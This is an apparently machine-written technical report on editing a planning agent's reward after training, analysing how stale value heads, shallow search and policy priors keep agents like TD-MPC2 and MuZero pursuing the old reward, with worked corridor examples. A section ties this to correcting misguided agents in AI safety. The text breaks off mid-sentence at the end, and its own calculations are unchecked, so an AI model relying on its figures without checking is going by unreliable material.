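# Editing a Planning Agent's Reward at Test Time: How Far Its Behavior Follows

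## What a reward edit changes in a planning agent

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting and scoring their outcomes. The scores come from a reward function, which gives every step a number, such as a high one for reaching a goal or a slightly negative one for burning fuel. In many planning agents, the reward function is a separate component that an engineer can change after training. A *reward edit* changes this component and leaves everything else the agent learned as it was.

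Training under the old reward also shapes a planning agent's estimates of the long-run future and its habits of action, and editing the reward leaves these unchanged. As a result, the edited agent may not pursue the new reward as well as it pursued the old one, though sometimes it does. Mathematics can partly determine how much its behavior follows the new reward. The rest has to be found by experiment, and experiments that change only the reward are rare.

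### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards; the definitions below follow a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes a *state*, such as the joint angles of a robot or the position on a chessboard, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a next state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for picking an action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^k. The discounted total is the *return*:

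$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Changing a single reward can therefore change the values of states many steps away.

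Suppose, for example, that an agent is in a corridor with an exit at each end. Reaching the left exit, T1, gives a reward of 4, and reaching the right exit, T2, gives 2. No other step gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. The agent is five moves from T1 and three from T2, so the return is 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62 for walking left and 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 for walking right, and the best policy goes left. If T1's reward drops to 1, the return for walking left falls to 0.66 and the best policy goes right, even though the reward has changed in only one place. The reward values come from a test that van Seijen and colleagues (2020) devised in *The LoCA Regret* to measure how quickly an agent's behavior changes everywhere after a local change in reward.

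### One decision, step by step

TD-MPC2 is a good agent to examine. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built it for simulated robots and other tasks with continuous movements, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s for such tasks. A model-based agent has a model of its environment that it can query about actions it has not taken. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function technically belongs to that model. A reward edit changes the reward function but not the part that predicts the next state, so it helps to use *world model* only for that part.

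When TD-MPC2 has to act, an encoder first compresses the observation into a vector, the latent state z. The *planner* then draws many candidate sequences of actions. Most come from a bell-shaped distribution that it is about to improve, and some come from the *policy prior*, a learned network that suggests promising actions. The world model simulates each sequence for H steps, where H is the *search depth*. The *reward predictor* scores each simulated step, and the *value head* estimates all the reward that lies beyond the last one. Counting steps from the present, the score of a plan is

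$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(z_k, a_k) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

where R is the reward predictor and Q the value head. The planner shifts its distribution toward the sequences that scored well, draws again, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It executes only the first action. At the next time step it plans afresh, taking the previous plan, moved along by one step, as its first guess.

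The value head accounts for what happens after the planner's H steps. Hansen and colleagues point out that a planner that only added up rewards over those steps would be unlikely to solve the full task. The value head becomes a drawback only when someone changes the reward.

### What the edit reaches and what it leaves

An edit to R alters the first term of the score directly. The rest of the agent carries the old reward to varying degrees.

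| Part | Role in a decision | What remains of the old reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Scores each simulated step | Nothing, if the edit replaces it whole |
| Value head | Scores what lies beyond the search depth | Its estimates are totals of old reward |
| Policy prior | Supplies some of the candidate plans | It learned to pick actions that the old value head rates highly |
| Encoder and world model | Predict the next latent state | Possibly a bias in what they represent |

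The value head Q is the clearest example of a component that a reward edit leaves unchanged. During training, Hansen and colleagues fit Q to the sum of the observed reward and γ times a slightly older copy of Q at the next state. Q therefore reflects only the original rewards, and it stays the same after R is replaced unless someone retrains it.

The policy prior reflects the old reward indirectly. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that the network learns by maximizing Q plus a bonus for varied choices. The prior's influence is also weaker, because it only affects which plans the planner samples. A bad suggestion can still lose to a higher-scoring plan, but only if the planner samples that better plan.

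The matter is less clear for the encoder and the world model. Hansen and colleagues train them jointly with R and Q, on a loss that adds up errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value. They do not train the latent state to reproduce the observation, because they argue that control needs accurate predictions of returns. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) places this in a wider family of methods that use reward or value information to train the world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) go further in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The hidden state of their game-playing agent, MuZero, only needs to support predictions of reward, value and policy. If the old reward never depended on the color of an object, such a state may omit color, and then an edit that rewards red objects has no color information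 to use. How often this happens has to be measured, since it cannot be determined from the architecture alone.

In the corridor, suppose the agent has a perfect world model, exact values for the old reward, and a search depth of three. An engineer lowers the reward at T1 from 4 to 1 in the reward predictor and changes nothing else. Three moves to the right reach T2 and score 1.62. Three moves to the left end two moves short of T1, where the value head still gives 3.6. Discounted, that is 2.62, so the agent goes left. Near T1, the search reaches the exit and uses the new reward of 1, but this is less than the discounted old value of the squares just in front of the exit. The agent therefore steps back, approaches again, and hovers there indefinitely without earning anything. With a search depth of nine, it would have walked to T2, because nine steps of discounting bring the old estimate below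 1.62.

Some task changes resemble reward edits but also alter other parts of the agent. One version of TD-MPC2 performs many tasks and uses a learned vector to identify the current one. All five learned parts take that vector as input, so switching it changes the value head's estimates and the prior's suggestions as well as the reward. A good result afterward is therefore weak evidence that changing the reward predictor alone would have worked.

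### Three kinds of edit

The broadest edit replaces the whole reward function. This is easy when the world model predicts quantities that a person can name, such as positions and speeds, because an engineer can write a new formula over them and give it to the planner. TD-MPC2 does not allow this as directly, because its latent states are unlabeled vectors and it has no decoder to turn them back into observations. A formula about joint angles would need another component to connect it to the latent states.

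A more limited edit changes the weights on fixed features. Here the reward has the form

$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

where φ lists features such as forward speed or energy use and w says how much each one counts. The edit swaps w for another set of weights. In exchange for the restriction, the value of any one policy becomes a weighted sum with the same weights, which is what the method of successor features exploits.

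An agent can also infer the new weights itself, without a person supplying them. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes an agent that infers its task by least squares from states with reward labels. In two tests with a simulated walker, the target speed stayed constant for the first 10,000 steps of a 30,000-step episode, then drifted. The agent struggled to follow because data from the early phase still influenced its estimate. It tracked the target better when the estimator gave less weight to old data, but discounting that data too steeply left the agent too uncertain and could also lead to poor behavior. The old reward can therefore affect the estimate of the new one before any value head is involved.

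The remaining option is to refit a reward head on frozen features. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, built an agent with the right anatomy for this. They first trained an image encoder and a latent world model on 3,000 episodes per task, with prediction as the objective. Then they froze the encoder E and fitted a head R to observations o with known scores y, by minimizing the average of

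$$\left(R(E(o)) - y\right)^2$$

The planner adds up this reward head's discounted predictions over the simulated steps and uses no value head. Zhang and colleagues held the reward head fixed and let the world model adapt to altered physics. Running the same regression on new scores would instead edit the reward, with no old value estimate to compete with it. The head still could not recover information that the frozen encoder discarded, and without a value head the planner would still not count any reward beyond its search depth.

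### The fraction followed

To compare edits across agents and tasks it helps to have one number. The *fraction followed* is a convention of this text and not a standard quantity in the field:

$$\text{fraction followed} = \frac{J_{\text{edited}} - J_{\text{unedited}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{unedited}}}$$

All three returns are measured under the new reward. J_edited is the agent's return after the edit, J_unedited is its return without the edit, and J_best is the highest return any policy could achieve. A fraction of 1 means that the edit achieved the best possible return, and 0 means that it gained nothing. The fraction is undefined if the unedited agent is already optimal under the new reward, and if the agent is close to optimal, small measurement errors can change the fraction a lot. J_best is often unknown. The return of an agent trained from scratch on the new reward can replace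 it, but if that agent is mediocre, the fraction may overstate how much the edit achieved.

The fraction measures success at the new task, not how much the agent's behavior changed. The hovering agent in the corridor earns 0, while the unedited agent would have earned 0.66 and the best policy 1.62, so the hovering agent's fraction is about −0.7. If it had walked to T2 in two episodes out of five and hovered in the rest, it would have averaged 0.65 and its fraction would have been almost exactly zero, even though it never did what the unedited agent does. A low fraction may therefore mean that the edit barely affected the planner or that it disrupted the planner, and one has to examine the agent's actions to know which.

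*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of hovering in simple agents on a grid with van Seijen's payoffs. After the reward at T1 fell, two of the planning agents mostly moved back and forth between the exits and earned 0 most of the time. An agent with no model did better because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the 1. These agents learned the new reward from experience, so this was not an edit in the strict sense, but the arithmetic that gives a negative fraction is the same.

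### The argument for fast adaptation, and the objection to it

Much of the interest in reward edits comes from AI safety. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback, then using it to train the agent. This separates what the agent is to achieve from how it achieves it. They argued that anyone who understands the reward function then knows what the agent is optimizing for. They also expected a model-based agent to adapt faster when the reward model changes, because it can use its own model of the environment to update its value estimates without further interaction. If that holds, correcting a misguided agent could be as quick as correcting its reward.

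The argument by Leike and colleagues assumes that the agent's values are recomputed, a step that a bare edit skips. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that keeps training, but it does not imply that a new reward predictor alone is enough. They also require the reward model to be accurate in states that the agent has never visited. They call the difference between the reward an agent has and the reward its behavior appears to maximize the *reward-result gap*. Stale values after an edit would be another source of this gap.

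Editing the reward may change little in the many planners that draw most of a plan's score from the value head. Board games are the clearest case. In MuZero's version of Go or chess, the only reward is the final result, so the value head supplies the whole score until the search reaches the end of the game. If the reward for winning were reversed mid-game, the agent would keep choosing the same moves. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing actions by the policy network alone. An agent run that way would not respond to a new reward predictor.

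Wan and colleagues give the most direct evidence on the missing step. Two of their simple agents learned the same kind of model and looked one step ahead in the same way. At each time step, one agent recomputed the value of a state picked at random from the whole grid, while the other recomputed only the value of the state it was in. They did about equally well on the original task. When the reward at T1 fell and training continued only in the area around T1, the first agent found the new best policy for the entire grid and the second did not. The 2018 argument therefore holds when an agent keeps updating values everywhere, but it fails for an otherwise similar agent that updates only the states it visits.

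Results for larger agents are more mixed than the objection suggests. MuZero failed van Seijen's test, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of that failure to stale values. Two other well-known agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly, but their problem was that the reward predictor learned the change badly. That weakness in the agents doesn't support the objection, since an edit would have set the correct reward by hand.

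Another reply to the objection in principle is that a deep enough search overrides the value head, which stores the results of earlier experience so that the planner need not search to the end. The corridor agent's search did this at nine steps. The two views differ on how deep a working planner searches relative to how far away its rewards are.

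## Theory: how search depth, old values and a policy prior limit an edit

In the last section's corridor, the edited agent stayed near the wrong exit at a search depth of three and walked to the best exit at a depth of nine. The depth an agent needs depends on the discount factor, the distance to the new reward, and how inaccurate the old value head is at the states where the simulation stops. A policy prior adds a separate limit. If it gives an action low probability, the planner rarely tries that action and gets little information about how the edit changed its value.

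### The score of a plan after an edit

Let r′ be the edited reward and V_old a value head that learned under the old one. For a plan through the states s_0, …, s_H, the score from the last section then becomes

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r'(s_k,a_k) \;+\; \gamma^H V_{\text{old}}(s_H)$$

State values keep the notation short, and the argument is the same for action values. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, scores plans this way. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) sets H to 5 and γ to 0.99. On most tasks, the planner runs six rounds per decision. In each round, it simulates 512 sampled action sequences and about 26 more from the policy prior, then keeps the 64 best.

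Suppose the edit changes the reward of any single step by at most δ. A fixed policy then gains or loses at most δ per step, so its value changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1−γ). This holds for every policy and therefore also for the best achievable value. If V_old was exact before the edit, it is now wrong by at most δ/(1−γ) in any state, and the planner discounts that error by γ^H:

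$$\text{error in the score} \;\le\; \gamma^H \,\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The same sum shows how much of an endless task lies within the search. The first H steps carry a share 1−γ^H of the total discounted weight, and the value head accounts for the rest. At γ = 0.99 the figures are:

| Search depth H | Share of weight inside the search | Largest old-value error in a score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 97δ |
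| 5 | 5% | 95δ |
| 7 | 7% | 93δ |
| 50 | 39% | 61δ |
| 230 | 90% | 10δ |

At TD-MPC's settings, the old value head therefore gets 95% of the weight. The discount factor matters as much as the depth. The search must run 22 steps to cover 90% of the weight at γ = 0.9, and about 2,300 steps at γ = 0.999.

These shares can overstate the problem, because a planner only compares plans with each other. Write e(s) for the best value of state s under the new reward minus V_old(s). When the planner compares plans A and B, the old value head distorts the comparison by

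$$\gamma^H \left[\, e(s_H^A) - e(s_H^B) \,\right]$$

An error in V_old that is the same in every state cancels when the planner compares actions. For example, adding a constant to every reward in an endless task produces the largest error the bound allows but changes no decision. Doubling every reward can change decisions, even though the best policy stays the same. V_old is then half as large as it should be, so the planner gives rewards inside the search twice their proper weight relative to rewards beyond it, and may choose a small nearby reward over a larger distant one.

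The distortion is also smaller in tasks where the agent can quickly undo its actions. Suppose it can reach any state from any other within m steps, and rewards lie between 0 and R. The best value of one state is then at least γ^m times that of any other, so two values differ by at most R(1−γ^m)/(1−γ). With m = 10 and γ = 0.99, that is 9.6R. Old and new values can disagree by twice this amount, so at a depth of five the distortion is at most about 18R, compared with 190R in the worst case. The search can contribute at most 4.9R, so the old values may still decide the outcome.

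### What a lookahead theorem guarantees

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a general bound for planners of this type, as part of the theory behind their agent LOOP. It limits how much return the agent loses against the best policy when its world model, its value head and its planner are all imperfect:

$$J^{*} - J_{H} \;\le\; \frac{2C + \epsilon_p + 2\gamma^H \epsilon_v}{1-\gamma^H}$$

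$$C = \epsilon_m \left[\, R_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} k\,\gamma^k \;+\; V_{\max}\, H\,\gamma^H \right]$$

Here ε_v is the value head's largest error in any state, and ε_p is how far the planner's plan falls short of the best plan under its own model. The model error ε_m is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the value head's estimates lie between 0 and V_max.

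The proof compares the agent's plan with the best plan over H steps. Scoring both with the imperfect value head adds at most 2γ^H ε_v to the gap between them, simulating both with the imperfect model adds at most 2C, and the imperfect planner adds ε_p. The agent then faces the same problem from the state it reaches, with the gap discounted by a further γ^H. Summing the series gives the factor 1/(1−γ^H).

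If the old values were exact, ε_v for a reward edit is at most δ/(1−γ). With a perfect model and planner, the bound on the loss is then 2γ^H/(1−γ^H) times δ/(1−γ). By the reasoning above, an agent that ignores the edit and keeps following the old best policy loses at most 2δ/(1−γ). The theorem's bound is lower than this only when γ^H is below one half, which at γ = 0.99 requires a search depth of at least 69. At a depth of five, the theorem's bound is 19 times the bound for the agent that ignores the edit. Agents with shallow search may lose far less than that, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

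The theorem does not directly cover TD-MPC either, because Sikchi and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent carries out all H steps of a plan before replanning, whereas TD-MPC replans at every step. They also quote an older lemma by Singh and Yee that helps here. Under this lemma, an agent that looks one step ahead with a value error ε loses at most 2γε/(1−γ).

Looking H steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead from more accurate values. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) defines a lookahead policy as one that applies the Bellman equation H−1 times to the agent's stored values and then picks the best next action. With a discount factor γ, each application multiplies the largest error in those values by at most γ. If the largest error in the stored values is ε_v, an agent that replans at every step with a perfect model therefore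 loses at most 2γ^H ε_v/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent must search at least 459 steps ahead before this guarantee improves on ignoring the edit.

A deeper search also relies more on the world model. Sikchi and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which depth reduces the effect of value errors but adds the effect of model errors. The model-error term C does grow with H, but the bound divides it by 1−γ^H, which also grows. If V_max is as large as the rewards allow, R_max/(1−γ), then C is proportional to 1−γ^H, and model error contributes 2γ ε_m R_max/(1−γ)² to the bound at every depth.

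The trade-off appears when values are smaller than that. If a goal gives reward only once and ends the episode, V_max equals R_max. At γ = 0.99, the contribution of model error then rises from about 590 ε_m R_max at a depth of 5 to 4,600 at 50 and 14,800 at 230. A deep search may therefore lose more from its own prediction errors than it gains by correcting for stale values.

Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for an agent like TD-MPC, whose world model predicts a single next state. If the true next state differs even slightly from the prediction, the distance is 1, its maximum. The theorem therefore gives no useful numbers for such a model, though its general form may still hold.

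A reward edit can also increase the model error. In a variant of the theorem, Sikchi and colleagues measure model error only on the states in the training data and add terms for how far the planner's behavior departs from the policy that collected those data. They note that the trade-off is then reasonable only if the data cover what the planner will do. An edit that sends the agent to new places increases the added terms, even though the world model is unchanged.

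Deeper search also takes more computation. With A actions in a deterministic environment, an exhaustive search to depth H examines about A^H action sequences. Efroni and colleagues give a method whose computation grows instead with the number of states reachable within H steps, a number that is small in a corridor and enormous in Go. TD-MPC samples plans instead of enumerating them. Hansen and colleagues report that it takes about 20 milliseconds per decision at its default depth of five and about 12 at a depth of one. If the time kept growing linearly, a depth of 230 would take nearly half a second, and finding a good plan of that length would probably require many more samples.

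### A corridor in which the reward moves

The following example was calculated for this report. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 stands in a corridor, four steps from the old goal on its left and eight steps from the new goal on its right. It can move or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the episode. During training, the left goal gave a reward of 1 and the right goal gave 0. An engineer then edits the reward predictor to swap these rewards. The agent has a perfect world model, a perfect planner and values that were exact for the old reward.

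Under the edited reward, entering the old goal gives no reward and ends the episode, so the planner avoids it. But the value head still assigns a value of 1 to the square next to the old goal. At any depth from three to seven, the search can't reach the new goal, and the best-scoring plan is to walk to that square and stay there until the simulation ends, for a score of 0.9^H. The agent replans at every step, so it keeps waiting there indefinitely.

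At a depth of eight, the search reaches the new goal. Walking right scores 0.9⁷ = 0.478, while waiting beside the old goal scores 0.9⁸ = 0.430, so the agent turns right. The fraction followed jumps from 0 to 1 between depths seven and eight, although the weight on the old value falls smoothly with depth. At shallower depths, the edit stops the agent from walking into the old goal but does not make it walk to the new one.

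Reaching the new reward is not always enough. For a goal d steps away that is worth w, the search must extend at least d steps, and the goal must also outscore waiting:

$$w\,\gamma^{d-1} > \gamma^H$$

If the new goal is worth only 0.5, walking right scores 0.239. Waiting scores 0.254 at a search depth of 13 and 0.229 at 14, so the agent needs a depth of 14 to turn right. A discount factor closer to 1 increases the required depth, because each step of waiting then lowers the score less. At γ = 0.99, the agent needs a depth of 76 in the same corridor, even though the new goal is still eight steps away.

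The agent's position at the time of the edit also matters. If it is next to the old goal, the new one is 11 steps away, and even a reward of 1 there requires a search depth of 11. The example also assumes that the agent breaks ties by going to the old goal as early as possible. Many slower plans score the same, and if the agent chose among them at random, one with a depth of six or seven could wander far enough to the right to find the new goal.

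Even a small edit can have this effect. Suppose an engineer lowers the goal's reward from 1 to w without moving the goal. When the agent is next to the goal, entering scores w and waiting scores γ^H. At TD-MPC's depth of five and γ = 0.99, waiting scores 0.951, so after any cut of more than 5% the agent waits beside the goal, even though entering is still the best option. This assumes exact old values, a goal that ends the episode and the freedom to stand still. In many robot tasks, reaching the goal doesn't end the episode, and the problem is milder or disappears.

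### Setting the old value to zero

An engineer could remove the value head and score each plan only on the rewards in its simulated steps. In the corridor, this works once the search is deep enough to reach the new goal. The agent turns right at a depth of eight even if the goal is worth only 0.5, whereas the agent with old values needed a depth of 14. It also enters a goal whose reward has only been lowered. Below a depth of eight, every plan scores zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

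Sikchi and colleagues treat a planner without a value head as one whose value head is zero everywhere, so its ε_v is the largest value that any state has under the true reward. After an edit, the old value head gives the better guarantee if its largest error is smaller than the largest new value. In the corridor with a new reward of 1, the old value head is wrong by at most 0.65 and the largest new value is 1, so the guarantee is better with the old value head. But this agent earns nothing extra by keeping it at any search depth, because the errors lie exactly where the planner has to choose.

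Experiments with an unchanged reward show that planners can fail without a good value head. Sikchi and colleagues tested a planner with LOOP's search depth and no value head, and it performed poorly on their robot tasks. In a simulation of a small car, planners without a value head also failed to learn to drift around a circle, which requires looking further ahead than their search did. Hansen and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator and a depth of ten but no value head. It did well on locomotion and failed on tasks with sparse rewards. These planners also differed in other ways from the ones they were compared with, such as the optimizer or the number of samples, so the comparisons do not measure the value head's contribution exactly. They do suggest that a short search can work without a value head when every step gives some reward.

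Penalties are often easier to add than goals. A planner only needs to detect an obstacle early enough to steer around it, and the old values may be nearly right again once it is past. Sikchi and colleagues built a version of LOOP that rejects plans whose predicted cost within the search depth exceeds a limit. Its value head does not include costs. In simulated navigation tasks, it reached higher reward than several established safe-learning methods, with similar or lower cost. However, the constraint applied throughout training, so it shaped the data the value head learned from. The result shows that a short search can enforce a local constraint, but it does not test adding one after training.

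### How a prior enters a sampled search

The analysis so far assumes that the planner finds the best plan under its own score. Real planners try a limited number of plans. In TD-MPC (Hansen et al.), only about 5% of these come from the policy prior, and the rest come from a distribution that starts out wide at every decision.

The prior may still matter in hard tasks. The simulated dog in their tests has 38 joint controls, so a five-step plan has 190 numbers, and 512 random samples cover very little of that space. Good suggestions from the prior are valuable there, but after an edit they are still suited to the old reward, which makes ε_p larger in the bound above.

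LOOP gives the prior a stronger role. Its planner weights each candidate plan τ in proportion to

$$p_{\text{prior}}(\tau)\; e^{L(\tau)/\eta}$$

where L is the plan's score and η sets how strongly the prior counts. If the prior makes an old plan 19 times as likely as a new one, the new plan needs a lead of 2.94η to draw level, since the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Sikchi and colleagues introduced this rule because the planner and the learned policy drifted apart during training, which can make the value estimates unstable. On a simulated walker, LOOP learned poorly without it. After a reward edit, that same divergence is what the engineer wants.

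### Tree search as a compromise with the prior

The prior has its clearest mathematical role in the tree search of AlphaZero and MuZero. The search runs many simulations from the current state. Each one follows known branches until it reaches a new state, obtains a value and a prior for that state from the network, and averages the result into the estimates along its path. At every state on the way, a rule known as PUCT picks the action with the highest

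$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Q is the current estimate of the action's value, π is the policy prior, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action in this state, and N is the total of these counts over all actions. The constant c weights the second term, a bonus for actions that the prior favors or the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the agent chooses its move according to the visit counts.

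Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that these visit counts approximate the solution of an optimization problem. The solution is the distribution y over actions that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, and KL(π, y) is the sum over all actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/y(a)). This sum is zero when y equals the prior π and grows as y departs from it. So tree search approximately maximizes value minus a penalty for departing from the prior.

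The formula for λ_N can be checked by counting one extra visit per action, which makes the share of visits ŷ(a) = (1+n(a))/(|A|+N). Substituting this into PUCT turns the bonus into λ_N π(a)/ŷ(a), with exactly the λ_N above. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write the multiplier as c/√N, which is nearly the same once N is much larger than |A|. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead print a multiplier that grows with √N. Taken literally, this would make the prior stronger as the search continues, so the version to use is the one by Grill and colleagues, in which λ_N shrinks once N exceeds the number of actions.

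Frankston and Howard also give a short derivation of the solution. The derivative of the objective with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ_N π(a)/y(a), which is the PUCT score again. At the optimum these scores must be equal for all actions, because otherwise shifting some probability toward the action with the higher score would help. Calling the common score α gives

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

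with α chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

A small example, again this text's own calculation, shows what this means for an edit. A state has two actions. The old reward favored the first, and the prior gives it 0.95 and the second 0.05. After the edit the first action is worth 0.4 and the second 0.6. With c = 1.25, the formula gives:

| Simulations N | λ_N | Share of the newly better action |
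|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.79 |

An agent that always plays the most-visited action switches at about 120 simulations, but one that plays actions in proportion to their visits keeps choosing the old action some of the time for much longer. The old action's share shrinks roughly as 1/√N and reaches 1% at about 350,000 simulations. Frankston and Howard illustrate the same slow decline with two slot machines and a prior that favors neither, where the search keeps sampling the worse machine indefinitely.

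The table assumes that both values are available to the search from the start. In practice, the search has to try an action to estimate its value, and a low prior can long delay the first try. In the version of the algorithm that Frankston and Howard describe, untried actions start with a value of zero. If the first simulation goes to the previously preferred action, the second action gets its first visit only at the 75th simulation, so its share at 50 simulations is zero instead of 0.29. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the first visit comes after about 104,000 simulations. Zero is a pessimistic starting value in this example because both actions are worth more, and a higher one would shorten the delay. Grill and colleagues point out that, in general, some actions may need many simulations before they are tried even once.

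They also propose choosing actions from the exact solution y instead of the visit counts. When the search finds a promising state, y changes at once, whereas visit counts need many more simulations to reflect it. The agent would therefore respond to an edit sooner once the search has tried the newly better action. This would not remove the penalty for leaving the prior or reveal the value of an action the search has never tried.

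Jacob and colleagues stress that the prior acts at every state in the tree, not only the current one. Suppose the agent must make several choices in a row to reach the new reward, each with the same values and prior as in the example. Of 50 simulations, about 15 take the newly better action at the first choice, about 2 take it again at the second, and probably none does at the third. Of 800 simulations, about 635 remain on the new path after the first choice, 490 after the second and 360 after the third. These figures again assume that the search is given the values in advance, so they are optimistic.

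The prior also affects the value estimates. Frankston and Howard describe a game in which going left gives a reward of 1 and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The best plan is to go right and then take the 2. But if the search valued the second choice by following a prior that gives both options equal probability, it would average −3 and 2 to −0.5, and going left would seem better. Only a search that also improves its choices further down the tree finds the best plan. A prior from the old reward can therefore make a good new plan look bad at the first step, before any penalty at the root applies.

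Staying close to the prior is sometimes desirable. Jacob and colleagues ran tree search with priors that imitate human players of chess and Go, and the search played more strongly than the priors alone while remaining human-like. A chess model trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of human moves without search. With 50 simulations, accuracy rose to 54.3% at c = 2 but fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5, as the search moved further from human habits. The reward did not change in these tests, but they show that c adjusts how closely play follows the prior. Someone who does not fully trust a new reward might also want a strong prior, to limit how far the agent's behavior changes.

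Lowering c is a less reliable way to make an agent follow an edit. It reduces the penalty for leaving the prior, but it also reduces the bonus that makes the search try unlikely actions. In the two-action example with untried actions at zero, lowering c from 1.25 to 0.5 delays the first visit to the better action from the 75th simulation to the 294th. Replacing the prior with an even one works better in this example. If the values are known, it raises the better action's share after ten simulations from 0.11 to 0.64. In Go, which has hundreds of legal moves, an even prior would spread a small number of simulations across so many moves that the search could hardly look ahead.

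## Theory: how distance from the training rewards limits an edit

In the last section, the edited agent failed because its value head still estimated returns under the old reward. If every reward is a weighted sum of known features, the agent can calculate the exact value of its old policies under the new weights without further training. But how well it then performs depends on whether it can combine what it learned to do for other rewards into good behavior for the new one.

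### Values that follow from new weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward w · φ(s, a), with weights w on fixed features φ. For a fixed policy π, the value of an action is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_0 \cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma^2 \phi_2 \cdot w + \dots\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

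$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\right] \cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The vector ψ contains the policy's *successor features*. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. If the features count apples and pears, ψ gives the expected number of each that the agent will collect, with later fruit counting for less. Successor features extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts future visits to states instead of totals of features.

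Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

An agent can therefore learn ψ with any method that learns values. Since w does not appear in this equation, ψ stays correct when w is edited to w′, and the policy's new value is ψ · w′. The agent can re-evaluate every stored policy this way with one new weight vector. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this works for any reward in the *span* of the features, meaning any reward that some choice of weights reproduces.

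Suppose the corridor from the last section has one feature that marks entry to the left goal and another that marks entry to the right goal, and the agent has stored only a policy of walking left. After the engineer swaps the rewards, the successor features give the square beside the left goal a value of 0, where the old value head still gave 1. The agent no longer has a reason to wait there, but it has no reason to walk right either. Every action scores zero unless the right goal is one step away, because the stored policy heads back left after the first step. If the agent had also stored a policy for the right goal, it would walk right from eight steps away, without any search.

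### Choosing among stored policies

An agent with several stored policies could evaluate each of them, pick the best and follow it to the end. *Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) instead makes the choice again in every state:

$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w'$$

In each state, the agent takes the action that looks best under any policy in its library, so different policies may supply the action in different states. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, choosing actions this way is at least as good as following any single stored policy, from every state. In any state, the agent could follow any stored policy i, so the action it chooses is worth at least as much as doing that. The same holds at every later step, so choosing this way throughout is worth at least as much as following policy i throughout.

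If the value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* states the guarantee as a strict improvement, which is too strong because no policy can beat a stored policy that is already optimal. GPI can do strictly better when different stored policies are best in different states. But if every stored policy is bad at the new task, GPI can also be bad at it and still meet the guarantee of doing no worse than the library.

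### A bound that grows with distance

Barreto and colleagues also limit the loss against the best possible policy for the new weights. Suppose the library holds optimal policies for the weights w_1, …, w_n, and let φ_max be the greatest length of any feature vector. Then

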